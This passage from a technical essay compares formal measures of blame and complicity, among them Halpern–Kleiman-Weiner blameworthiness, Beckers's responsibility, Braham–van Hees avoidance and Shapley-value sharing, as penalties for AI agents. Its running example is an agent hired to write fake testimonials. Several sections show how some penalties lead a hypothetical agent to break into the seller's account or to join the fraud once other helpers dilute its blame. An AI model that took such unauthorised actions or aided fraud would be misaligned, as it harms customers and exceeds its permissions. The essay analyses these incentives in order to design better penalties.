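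### When the alternative is costly

The degree of blame takes no account of what else an agent could have done, or what the agent would have had to sacrifice to do it. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Tom would have lived if Bob had acted, so Bob's degree of responsibility is 1. If Bob knew the facts, his degree of blame is also 1, even though most people would not blame him.

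Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this case to motivate the degree of blameworthiness. Let a be the act, a′ an alternative and φ the harm. The first part of the score measures how much more likely the harm is if the agent does a instead of a′:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(φ if the agent does a) − P(φ if the agent does a′))

The second part reduces this if the alternative would have been more costly. An action's cost, c, can include effort, time, emotional strain and danger:

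blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. If an alternative costs no more than the act, the fraction is 1, so it does not reduce blameworthiness.

N determines how much a high cost excuses. It has to be greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less a given cost excuses. In Bob's case δ is 1, because Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself. Suppose that dying costs Bob 100 and doing nothing costs him 0. If N is 101, his blameworthiness for doing nothing is 1/101, or about 0.01. If N is 1,000, it is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation, so the formula leaves whoever chooses N to decide how much sacrifice morality demands.

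In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) computed the score from models trained on data, including a survey about runaway trolleys. In one scenario, a trolley is heading for a hundred people, and the participant's family may be on the side track. When the probability that the family was there rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the participant's blameworthiness for the hundred deaths, if they did nothing, fell from 0.153 to 0.110. The chance of saving the hundred had not changed, but saving them was now more likely to kill the family.

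The score applies to one outcome at a time, so a better alternative counts only if it would have made that particular harm less likely. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If we ignore costs, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

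Taking the maximum over alternatives can also make a helpful act blameworthy. In Hammond and Belle's survey, flipping a switch had a 0.6 chance of diverting the trolley away from five people. Flipping it had a blame score of 0 for their deaths when compared with doing nothing, but its overall score was 0.307 because the participant could have jumped in front of the trolley and saved everyone else.

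This is a serious problem for an agent-relative penalty. If costs are ignored, an act's blameworthiness is the probability of harm given that act, minus the lowest probability of harm under any available act. The amount subtracted is the same for every act, so the penalty ranks the agent's options exactly as a penalty on the harm itself would. In the earlier example, agent 1 would therefore still break into the seller's account, as it does under the agent-neutral penalty. Including costs weakens this incentive only to the extent that breaking in is costly.

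Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a remedy when they discuss praise. It would be strange to praise Bob for Tom's survival merely because he could have shot Tom and didn't. They therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default action, which is typically doing nothing. A designer could likewise measure blame by comparing every act with refusing. Refusing would then score 0 however many other people went on to commit the fraud, and agent 1 would have no reason to break in.

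### The two scores for fake testimonials

Suppose again that the seller is certain to submit and each of the other four writers contributes independently, now with probability p. If agent 1 writes, the fraud succeeds as long as at least two others do. The probabilities are:

| Others who write | Agent 1's responsibility | Probability if p = 0.5 | Probability if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.0037 |
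| 2 | 1 | 0.3750 | 0.0486 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.2500 | 0.2916 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.0625 | 0.6561 |

Multiplying each responsibility by its probability and adding up gives the degree of blame for writing:

- p = 0.5: 0.375 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.0625 × 1/3 ≈ 0.52
- p = 0.9: 0.0486 × 1 + 0.2916 × 1/2 + 0.6561 × 1/3 ≈ 0.41

For blameworthiness, compare writing with refusing and leave costs aside for now. If agent 1 refuses, the fraud needs at least three of the other four. The rise in its probability is:

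- p = 0.5: 0.6875 − 0.3125 = 0.375
- p = 0.9: 0.9963 − 0.9477 ≈ 0.05

The rise equals the probability that exactly two others write, the only case in which agent 1 is pivotal. If three or four others write, the fraud succeeds whatever agent 1 does, so those cases cancel in the subtraction. The degree of blame also counts the pivotal case in full, but it adds partial weight for the cases where three or four others write, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the total when p = 0.9.

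Blameworthiness is also about 0.05 when p = 0.1, in this case because the fraud is almost certain to fail even with agent 1's help. The degree of blame is about 0.05 at p = 0.1 but 0.41 at p = 0.9. An agent that helps with a fraud nearly certain to succeed therefore has the same blameworthiness as one that helps with a fraud nearly certain to fail, but about eight times the blame.

With a fee of 1 and λ = 5, a penalty based on blame is about 2.6 at p = 0.5 and 2.1 at p = 0.9, so agent 1 refuses in both cases. A penalty based on blameworthiness is about 1.9 at p = 0.5, which still deters agent 1, but only 0.24 at p = 0.9. Under this second penalty, agent 1 takes the fee and writes once p rises above about 0.76.

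The expectation that others will help can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose all five agents have the blameworthiness penalty and each is certain that the others will write. None of them thinks its own testimonial matters, so all five write and the fraud succeeds. Under the degree of blame, an agent with the same expectation faces a penalty of 5/3, which is more than the fee, so it refuses.

This advantage does not depend much on exactly how fast responsibility falls. Halpern mentions that halving an act's responsibility for each change needed to make it pivotal may be more intuitive in some contexts. Responsibility would then be 1/2ᵏ instead of 1/(k + 1), and the degree of blame at p = 0.9 would be about 0.36.

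Including costs makes the blameworthiness penalty even weaker. If the lost fee counts as a cost of refusing, the objective counts the fee twice, once as a reward for writing and once as an excuse for it. With N = 2 and p = 0.5, the fee of 1 halves the penalty from about 1.9 to 0.94, and agent 1 now writes. A larger fee would reduce the penalty further. The designer can avoid this by counting only burdens such as danger as costs, not payments, though an agent that estimates its own burdens could exaggerate them.

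Blameworthiness is easier to compute than the degree of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that it takes time polynomial in the number of situations and actions. To compute the degree of blame, the agent must find, for each situation, the smallest set of changes that would make its act pivotal, which is intractable in the worst case. For both measures, the number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hammond and Belle reduce this number by using logical constraints to exclude impossible combinations of values. In their trolley model, this left 180 combinations out of more than eight million.

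### The fishermen and the lake

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that blameworthiness nearly vanishes when others are likely to contribute. They describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a version in which a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out.

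If a fisherman thinks that each of the others will overfish with a probability of 0.2, he can be about 99.7% sure that the fish will die out whatever he does. His own overfishing matters only if exactly nine others overfish, so it raises the probability that they die out by less than 0.002. This increase is his degree of blameworthiness, and allowing for the income he would lose by holding back would lower it further.

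Judging the fisherman by what he should have believed does not raise his score, because he was right. The doctor could have corrected the belief behind his low score by reading the warning, but a better-informed fisherman would be even more certain that the fish were doomed. Friedenberg and Halpern call the result problematic because the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each fisherman might score far less than an equal share of the blame.

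Yet they defend a very low score in a case with the same structure. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner if he loses. They think it reasonable that Jones's blameworthiness for Smith's victory is 0 if the army is certain to succeed, though they doubt that anyone could be certain of this. The difference may be that Jones can do nothing about the army, alone or with other voters, while the fishermen are one another's backup. Each fisherman's excuse depends on the others doing what he is trying to excuse.

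Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, which could have saved the fish and so has a blameworthiness close to 1. The group's blame must then be divided among its members, and they think Chockler and Halpern's measures may help with this. If a fisherman is certain that all 99 others will overfish, 90 of them would have to stop before his choice became pivotal. His degree of blame is therefore 1/91, slightly more than an equal share of 1/100, while his degree of blameworthiness is 0.

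## Avoiding being a cause or lowering the chance of harm

If a fisherman is certain that everyone else will overfish, whether he overfishes makes no difference to the chance that the fish die out, but it does affect whether he is one of the causes. A penalty could therefore target either P(H | a), the probability that the harm H occurs if the agent does a, or P(a causes H), the probability that H occurs and the agent's act is among its causes.

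Refusing to help usually lowers both. When an action lowers one and raises the other, the designer has to decide which matters more.

### Responsibility as avoidable causation

Braham and Van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), base responsibility on the probability of being a cause. On their account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *Agency.* The agent chose its act autonomously.
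2. *Causation.* The act was a NESS cause of the outcome.
3. *Avoidance.* The agent had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to be a cause.

The avoidance condition relies on a quantity called the avoidance potential of an act. In a 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees counted the combinations of other people's choices in which the act would not be a cause, considering only choices that rational people might make. A later version, which Braham and van Hees give in *Voids or Fragmentation*, weights each combination by its probability, so that

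avoidance potential of a = 1 − P(a causes H)

If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will fire, both are responsible even though neither could have saved the victim. Each assassin is a cause of the death with probability 1 if he shoots and probability 0 if he doesn't. The avoidance condition requires only that an agent could have avoided being a cause, not that it could have changed the outcome.

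A person can help cause an outcome without being responsible for it. In the 2000 American presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together received more votes than he did in each state. Under the NESS test, the votes for Gore and for Nader were all causes of Bush's victory, because those voters could have defeated him by uniting behind one candidate. Braham and van Hees hold that Gore's voters were not responsible, since voting for Gore was the option least likely to contribute to a Bush victory, but that Nader's voters were, because they could have voted for Gore.

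An alternative must also be reasonable. Suppose a driver gives his car to an armed carjacker, who then uses it in a bank robbery. The driver contributed to the robbery, but he could have avoided doing so only by risking his life, so he is not responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula also takes into account how burdensome the alternatives are, but it reduces the blame score gradually.

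Sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each guesses between a station and a café. If both places are equally likely, neither friend had a choice that was less likely to cause them to miss each other. Braham and van Hees prove that a group can rule out such voids and also hold everyone who is responsible to account for the same features of the outcome only if one member dictates the result. A designer who penalises several agents on this basis must therefore accept either that some harms will go unpenalised or that different agents will be penalised for different aspects of the same harm.

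Defining the acts as strategies creates another problem. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim, and another plans to shoot the victim only if the first doesn't use the poison. The second never fires, but his plan was enough to guarantee the death, so it is a cause under the NESS test. In the 2009 draft, Braham and van Hees acknowledge this and say such cases need a model of the successive moves. Without one, a penalty would apply to a writer who was only on standby as well as to one who supplied a fake testimonial.

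Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends instead on the probability of the outcome, and it is 0 for the two assassins and the fisherman. Braham and van Hees would hold the fisherman responsible if he could reasonably have fished little enough not to contribute.

### A bomb with two switches

These approaches agree in many cases, but Beckers devised one where they conflict. A bomb has two switches and three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1.

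| Assassin 2's choice | If switch 1 is off (0.4) | If switch 1 is on (0.6) | P(explosion) | P(Assassin 2 causes it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn switch 2 on | Explosion; he is a cause | Explosion; he is not a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave switch 2 off | No explosion | Explosion; he is a cause | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lower right case is surprising. If switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, the first and third detonators both work. The first works only because switch 2 is off, so leaving it off is one of the causes of the explosion, even though the third detonator would have set off the bomb anyway. Beckers shows that NESS, CNESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition all give these probabilities.

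An assassin who wants to minimise his chance of causing the explosion will therefore turn the switch on and guarantee that the bomb explodes. Suppose he does so and Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off. The explosion would not have happened without him, yet he does not meet Braham and van Hees's avoidance condition because he chose the option less likely to make him a cause. Beckers concludes that raising the probability of the outcome matters more than raising the probability of causing it.

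This changes his earlier position. In *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, Beckers (2019) also asked whether an alternative was less likely to be a cause, and objected mainly to Braham and van Hees's use of game theory.

The bomb example depends on treating inaction as a cause. If leaving a switch alone never counted as a cause, the probability of 0.6 in the last column would become 0, and minimising causation would lead the assassin to leave the switch off. But excluding inaction doesn't remove the conflict in every case, because refusing to take part can also make a harm more likely.

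### Outcome first, causation second

Beckers does not discard the probability of causation, because of cases like a firing squad. If ten marksmen are each certain that the others will shoot, none of them raises the probability of the prisoner's death. A definition that considers only that probability holds none of them responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. His own definition says that an agent who does a is responsible for H if both of these conditions hold:

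1. *Causal condition.* The act a is a CNESS cause of H.
2. *Epistemic condition.* By the agent's own probabilities, some alternative a′ either
   - made the harm less likely, so that P(H | a) > P(H | a′), or
   - made the harm equally likely but was less likely to cause it, so that P(H | a) = P(H | a′) and P(a causes H) > P(a′ causes H).

The assassin who turns on switch 2 is responsible because leaving it off would have made the explosion less likely. Each marksman is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting, even though the death would have been just as likely.

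Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. Let a″ be the action that makes the harm least likely, or, if several actions tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. An agent that is not responsible has a degree of 0. Otherwise its degree is

d = [P(H | a) − P(H | a″)] + α · max(0, P(a causes H) − P(a″ causes H))

where α sets the weight of causation relative to the outcome.

In the testimonial example with four other possible writers, suppose that agent 1 can only write or refuse. Refusing is then a″. It makes the fraud less likely, or at least no more likely, and it never causes the fraud. If agent 1 writes, it is a cause whenever the fraud succeeds. With α = 0.5, its scores for writing are:

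| Probability that each other agent writes | Rise in the chance of fraud | Rise in the chance of causing it | Beckers's degree | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Leaving costs aside, agent 1's degree of blameworthiness is the rise in the chance of fraud. When it reaches 0, Beckers's degree has fallen only to α, and it stays there however many more writers join. With a hundred other writers instead of four, all certain to write, the degree of blame would be 1/99 and Beckers's degree would still be 0.5. This is a considerable advantage for a penalty, because extra helpers can't dilute it further.

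An agent's score still depends on what it expects the others to do. In one of Beckers's examples, two assassins both shoot, and either shot is enough to kill. One is known to be reliable, while the other almost never shoots. If both know that the reliable one shoots with probability 0.9 and the hesitant one with probability 0.1, the reliable assassin raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 1 and scores 0.9 + α, while the hesitant one raises it from 0.9 to 1 and scores 0.1 + α. If both shots are needed, the hesitant assassin raises the chance of death by more and gets the higher score. Beckers notes that this matches experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado, in which people assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically if either act was enough, and to the agent who acted atypically if both were needed.

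An outcome-based rule can also cover surplus help without measuring causation. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, consider committees whose members know nothing about how the others will vote. A member is responsible for a decision unless her vote maximally avoided it, meaning that no other vote she could have cast would have avoided it in all the same cases and at least one more. When all members vote in favour, nobody could have changed the result alone, but each is responsible because a vote against would have stopped the decision under some other combination of votes.

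By the same reasoning, refusing is better than writing for avoiding the fraud, because it prevents the fraud if exactly two others write and never helps it succeed. Agent 1 would therefore be responsible for writing even if it was sure that all four others would write. But the rule does not depend on how probable each combination of the others' choices is, so agents would also be responsible for acts that contribute to a harm only through a remote coincidence.

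### The better forger

Minimising causation seems closer to the ordinary idea of complicity, which concerns what an agent contributes to a wrong. It is also less demanding, since an agent can stay out of a fraud without working out how to defeat it. But an agent that follows this rule may refuse to help even when refusing makes matters worse.

Suppose two other agents have written convincing testimonials and the seller needs a third. Agent 1 writes badly, and its testimonial would get past the marketplace with probability 0.6. If agent 1 refuses, the seller will hire a better forger, whose testimonial would get through with probability 0.9, including every case where agent 1's would have.

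| Agent 1's action | P(fraud) | P(agent 1 causes it) |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Refusing causes the fraud when the forger's testimonial passes and agent 1's would have failed, because the fraud would not have happened if agent 1 had written the testimonial. An agent that minimises causation still refuses, which makes the seller's customers more likely to lose their money. It would have even more reason to refuse if refusals never counted as causes.

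An agent that minimises the probability of harm writes the testimonial. On Beckers's definition, it is not responsible for the fraud at all, even if the testimonial causes it, because no alternative made the fraud less likely or equally likely. The result would be the same if the forger's chance of success were 0.601, since causation matters in that definition only when the outcome probabilities are exactly equal. On Lepora and Goodin's account, agent 1 would still be complicit, since it knowingly contributed to a wrong. Perhaps it should write the testimonial anyway, but a measure that gives it zero complicity leaves out its contribution to the fraud.

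Caution also makes practical sense because Agent 1 may have only the seller's word that a better forger exists. A fraudster can recruit an agent that puts the outcome first by persuading it that someone more harmful will otherwise do the job. An agent that minimises causation is harder to recruit this way.

### Writing, refusing and breaking in

The outcome-based rules also bring back agent 1's reason to break into the seller's account. Suppose again that all four other agents have written, that a break-in takes 0.5 in effort and that a testimonial earns 1. This time a break-in works only half the time, and agent 1 can write whether or not it breaks in. For now, count agent 1 as a cause only if it writes and the fraud succeeds. If agent 1 puts each rule ahead of reward and uses reward only to break ties, it chooses as follows:

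| Action | Reward | P(fraud) | P(agent 1 causes it) | Rule that leads to this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 1 | 1 | 1 | None (highest reward) |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minimise causation |
| Break in and write | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Minimise the probability of fraud |
| Break in and refuse | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Beckers's ordering |

Minimising the probability of fraud leads agent 1 to attack the seller while taking its money. The fraud does not need the testimonial, so this rule gives agent 1 no reason to withhold it. Beckers's ordering does give agent 1 a reason to withhold it, but agent 1 still attacks the seller by breaking in.

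The ordering is therefore mainly agent-neutral as a rule for choosing actions. An agent's own part in the fraud matters only when two actions make the fraud exactly equally likely, which will rarely happen outside constructed examples.

Beckers's definition of responsibility is more promising than the ordering alone because it includes the causal condition. He suggests that an AI system could try to avoid responsibility for harmful outcomes. If refusing never counts as a cause, an agent that refuses is never responsible, even for harm it could have prevented. A penalty on the agent's expected responsibility would then be agent-relative and would give it no reason to break in.

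But CNESS does sometimes count refusing as a cause. If a break-in would have worked, attempting one would have prevented the fraud, so agent 1's decision not to attempt one is a but-for cause. Refusing without breaking in therefore causes the fraud with probability 0.5. Breaking in and refusing is the only action with no chance of causing it, so even an agent that minimises causation now attacks the seller.

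As with blameworthiness, the designer can keep the penalty agent-relative by using refusal as the baseline, here in place of a″ in Beckers's formula. Refusal then scores 0. The designer must also keep the difference in the probability of harm from falling below zero, or agent 1 could use a break-in to offset the penalty for its testimonial. With these changes, and with λ = 5 and α = 0.5, refusing is the best of the four actions.

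## Dividing blame among the members of a group

Treating the hundred fishermen as a single agent makes the group blameworthy even though each member's own score is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern score the group on what its members could have achieved together and how burdensome coordinating would have been, then divide that score among the members.

### What the group could have done

The fishermen could coordinate in many ways. They might lobby politicians to cap the catch, install sensors to monitor each boat, or take everyone out on the lake to build a sense of shared responsibility. A causal model of all these plans would be impractically large, so Friedenberg and Halpern represent each plan only by the probabilities it would lead to and its cost.

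Let E be the probabilities as things stand, E′ the probabilities that a plan would lead to, and c(G, E) the cost to group G of bringing about E, including the cost of what its members then do. The group's blameworthiness for an outcome φ, relative to E′, is

[P(φ) under E − P(φ) under E′] × (N − max(c(G, E′) − c(G, E), 0)) / N

where a negative difference in probability counts as zero. The group's overall score is the highest that any feasible plan gives. This is the formula for a single agent with plans in place of actions, and N again determines how much a high cost excuses.

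Suppose that each fisherman overfishes with probability 0.2 and that sensors would reduce this to 0.05. The probability that the fish die out would then fall from about 0.998 to 0.028. If installing the sensors costs a tenth of N, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.87. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating might cost nearly N, and the group's blameworthiness would be close to zero. A plan counts if the fishermen could have carried it out, whether or not they wanted to.

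### Three axioms and the Shapley value

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing a group's blame:

- *Efficiency.* The members' scores add up to the score of the whole group. This rules out giving everybody zero. It does not apply to smaller groups, because a few fishermen who could not have saved the fish by themselves may still deserve a share of the blame.
- *Symmetry.* Renaming the agents does not change their scores, so two members with the same options, costs and effects get the same score. This rules out choosing a scapegoat.
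- *Strong monotonicity.* If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one situation as in another, its score in the first situation is at least as high. This rules out always dividing the total equally, since an agent's equal share can fall even when it adds more to every group.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Let the members join the group one at a time, record how much each adds to the group's score on joining, and average over all possible orders. For n agents, the score of agent j is

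sum over groups G that contain j of [(|G| − 1)! (n − |G|)! / n!] × [score of G − score of G without j]

where |G| is the number of members in G. A larger group can do whatever a smaller group inside it can do, so no member ever lowers a group's score by joining, and no member's share is negative.

If the hundred fishermen are alike, each gets a hundredth of 0.87, or about 0.009. That is roughly five times his individual degree of blameworthiness, but still small. Whether it is too small depends on the unit of harm. If the harm is the loss of a hundred livelihoods, his share is nearly one livelihood.

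### A committee that fails to pass a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the method with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that the bill should pass, but members may benefit from voting against it, for example because their constituents dislike it. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Member 1 believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed that members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, and that each member who did so would raise everyone else's probability of voting yes by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. Other members' beliefs differ from hers in one respect each, and Friedenberg and Halpern score each member by that member's own beliefs and costs:

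| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's score | Member's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds 3 points per member, not 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per member, not 100 | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others vote yes with probability 0.4, not 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

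Setting N to 5,000 reproduces these figures. If member 1 votes no, pressure from all seven raises the bill's chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.998. This costs 700, so the group's score is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or 0.390. The plan doesn't include changing her vote, because that would add almost nothing to the bill's chance of passing once all seven apply pressure, and it would cost 2,000.

Her vote matters in smaller groups, which can't apply as much pressure. Changing it is the best plan for any group of one or two that includes her. Member 2 can change her own vote more easily, so changing it is the best plan for any group of up to four that includes her. This raises Member 2's share of the blame to 0.120, although the group's score stays the same. A member who can easily change her vote is therefore more to blame for not changing it, but an agent can also reduce its blame by making its own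 refusal harder.

Member 3's result is less intuitive. She thinks pressure works less well, which lowers the group's score, but her own score is higher than member 1's because the others can achieve less without her. On member 1's beliefs, six people applying pressure make the bill almost certain to pass, and a seventh adds only 0.003 to the group's score. On member 3's beliefs, the seventh adds 0.026, and changing her own vote becomes the best plan for groups of three that include her. Weaker pressure doesn't always raise a member's score, since the change depends on the costs, the effects and N.

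### Shares of the fraud

In the testimonials case, a coalition scores 1 if its members' acts are enough for the fraud and 0 otherwise. If exactly three agents write, the fraud requires all three and the seller, so a coalition scores 1 only once the last of the four joins. Each of the four is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/4 of the blame.

With five writers, the seller completes the coalition whenever at least three writers have already joined. This happens if the seller joins fourth, fifth or sixth, so the seller's share is 1/2. The writers split the other half equally, at 1/10 each. Friedenberg and Halpern score each coalition by whether it could have prevented the fraud, which gives the same shares if coordination is free.

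In general, each of m writers gets 3/(m(m + 1)):

| Writers | Seller's share | Each writer's share | Each writer's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 3/20 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 1/24 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value reflects the fact that the fraud can do without any one of five writers but not without the seller. This seems right as a comparison between them, but the Shapley value is a weak penalty. With a fee of 1 and λ = 5, agent 1 refuses when three write but accepts once there is one surplus writer. Under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, agent 1 does not accept until there are eight writers. The weakness matters in practice because agents in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) already weigh a Shapley share of responsibility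 against their reward.

The problem is worse when coordination is difficult or impossible. If five writers have no way to contact one another, no group of writers could have agreed to refuse, and no single refusal would have stopped the fraud. Only groups that include the seller could have prevented it, so the seller gets 1 and every writer gets 0. Strangers who each sell a testimonial to the same fraudster would therefore go unpenalised, which scoring the group was supposed to prevent.

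The shares also depend on whether the members form blocs. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares the Shapley value with alternatives and applies these methods to systems of several AI agents. One alternative, the Owen value, takes the division into blocs as fixed and has all the members of one bloc join, one after another, before the next bloc begins. Suppose that one firm runs writers 2 to 5 while agent 1 works alone. The seller and the firm can commit the fraud without agent 1, but neither can commit it with only agent 1's help. The Owen value therefore gives the seller 1/2, each of the firm's writers 1/8, and agent 1 nothing.

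### A reason to police the others

Member 6 of the committee voted for the bill but still has a score of 0.022, exactly a seventh of the group's score. All of it is for pressure she could have put on the others. Under Member 1's beliefs, each of her colleagues likewise gets a score of about 0.053, however they decided to vote.

A penalty based on these scores would give every member a reason to police the others. Some policing is welcome, such as a writer warning the marketplace about a fraud, and most people would blame a colleague who could have prevented a disaster with one remark. But the formula considers only a plan's effects and costs, so it doesn't distinguish persuasion from threats or sabotage with the same effects and costs.

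Suppose that agent 1 knows the other four will write and that it could stop the fraud for certain by breaking into the seller's account. If it refuses to write, three kinds of group could have prevented the fraud: any that includes the seller, any that includes agent 1, and any that includes at least two of the four writers. Ignoring costs, agent 1's Shapley share is 0.3, the same as the seller's, while those who wrote get 0.1 each. If agent 1 writes as well, its share is 0.4. With the earlier rewards and λ = 5, its options are:

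| Agent 1's action | Reward | Share of blame | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the testimonial | 1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Break into the account | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Agent 1 breaks in, as it would under an agent-neutral penalty. Refusing is the worst option, because it gives up the fee and still leaves most of the blame.

The designer can avoid this by counting only plans in which members withdraw their own contributions. Then an agent that refuses to take part adds nothing to any group and scores 0. The drawback is that a member who could easily have stopped the others is not blamed for standing by. This seems acceptable if the designer wants the agent to stay out of wrongdoing and has other ways to encourage it to report what it sees.

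### Which methods reward better performance

A penalty should not rise when an agent improves its behaviour. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call this property performance monotonicity. They study teams that work towards a common reward, and they divide blame for the gap between the team's reward and the most it could have got. If one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, and the team does at least as well as before, that agent's blame must not increase.

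No method of assigning blame can satisfy performance monotonicity, efficiency, symmetry and invariance together. Invariance means that an agent gets zero blame if it never adds to what any group could have gained. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 otherwise.

If both agents choose 0, the team falls short by 2. Their positions are identical, so each gets a blame of 1. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and falls short by only 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, alone or together with agent 1, so it gets no blame by invariance, and agent 1 gets all 1.1 by efficiency. Agent 1's blame has therefore risen from 1 to 1.1, even though its choice made the team better off.

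The Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and invariance, so it can punish improvement in this way. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare it with several other methods:

- *Marginal contribution* charges each agent with the improvement it could have made alone while the others kept to their policies. This satisfies performance monotonicity, but it can over-blame, meaning that the agents' scores add up to more than the team's total shortfall.
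- *The Banzhaf index* averages what an agent adds to each group, as the Shapley value does, but gives every group the same weight. It can over-blame as well, and it fails performance monotonicity.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, takes each group's possible improvement and divides it equally among the members who can ever make a difference, then averages over all groups. It never over-blames. It guarantees a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies only when the set of agents who can ever make a difference stays the same.

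Applied to the testimonials, with free coordination and a harm of 1, the methods give:

| Method | Each of three writers | Each of five writers | Seller, with five writers | Total, with five writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/8 | 3/16 | 1/2 | 1.44 |
| Average participation | 1/4 | 0.12 | 1/6 | 0.76 |

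Average participation leaves about a quarter of the blame unassigned when there are five writers. In an experiment with four agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that average participation assigned less total blame as more agents had to change their behaviour together to improve the result. This is a drawback for a complicity penalty, because surplus helpers increase the number of people who would have to withdraw.

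In another experiment, one agent moved a figure through a grid while a second could override its moves but was penalised for doing so. The second agent decided when to override using a model of the first that could be wrong. Its blame was lowest when the model was right under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. Under those last two measures, an agent minimising its blame would have had a reason to act on a false model of its partner.

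Later work has moved from a team's average performance to particular outcomes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* extends Chockler and Halpern's score to agents that act many times. Under a plain count of necessary changes, an agent could lower its score by misbehaving more, because more of its actions would then have to change to alter the outcome. The extended score removes that incentive. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value more narrowly, to divide among the agents the part of one action's effect on the outcome that runs through their later behaviour.

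*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats an objection to using the Shapley value at all, which is that it may assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. This objection is persuasive when a worthwhile project goes wrong and the hardest worker takes most of the blame. It is weaker against a penalty for complicity, because the task is the fraud and contributing more to it is a reason for more blame.

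### When nobody is responsible

The computer scientist Pavel Naumov and several co-authors use a stricter test. They hold an agent responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Under this test, more than one agent may be responsible for an outcome, or none may be.

Suppose two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call this diffusion of responsibility and treat it as a defect, because each factory can blame the other. For a penalty, it is an advantage, because penalizing both factories gives each a reason to stop.

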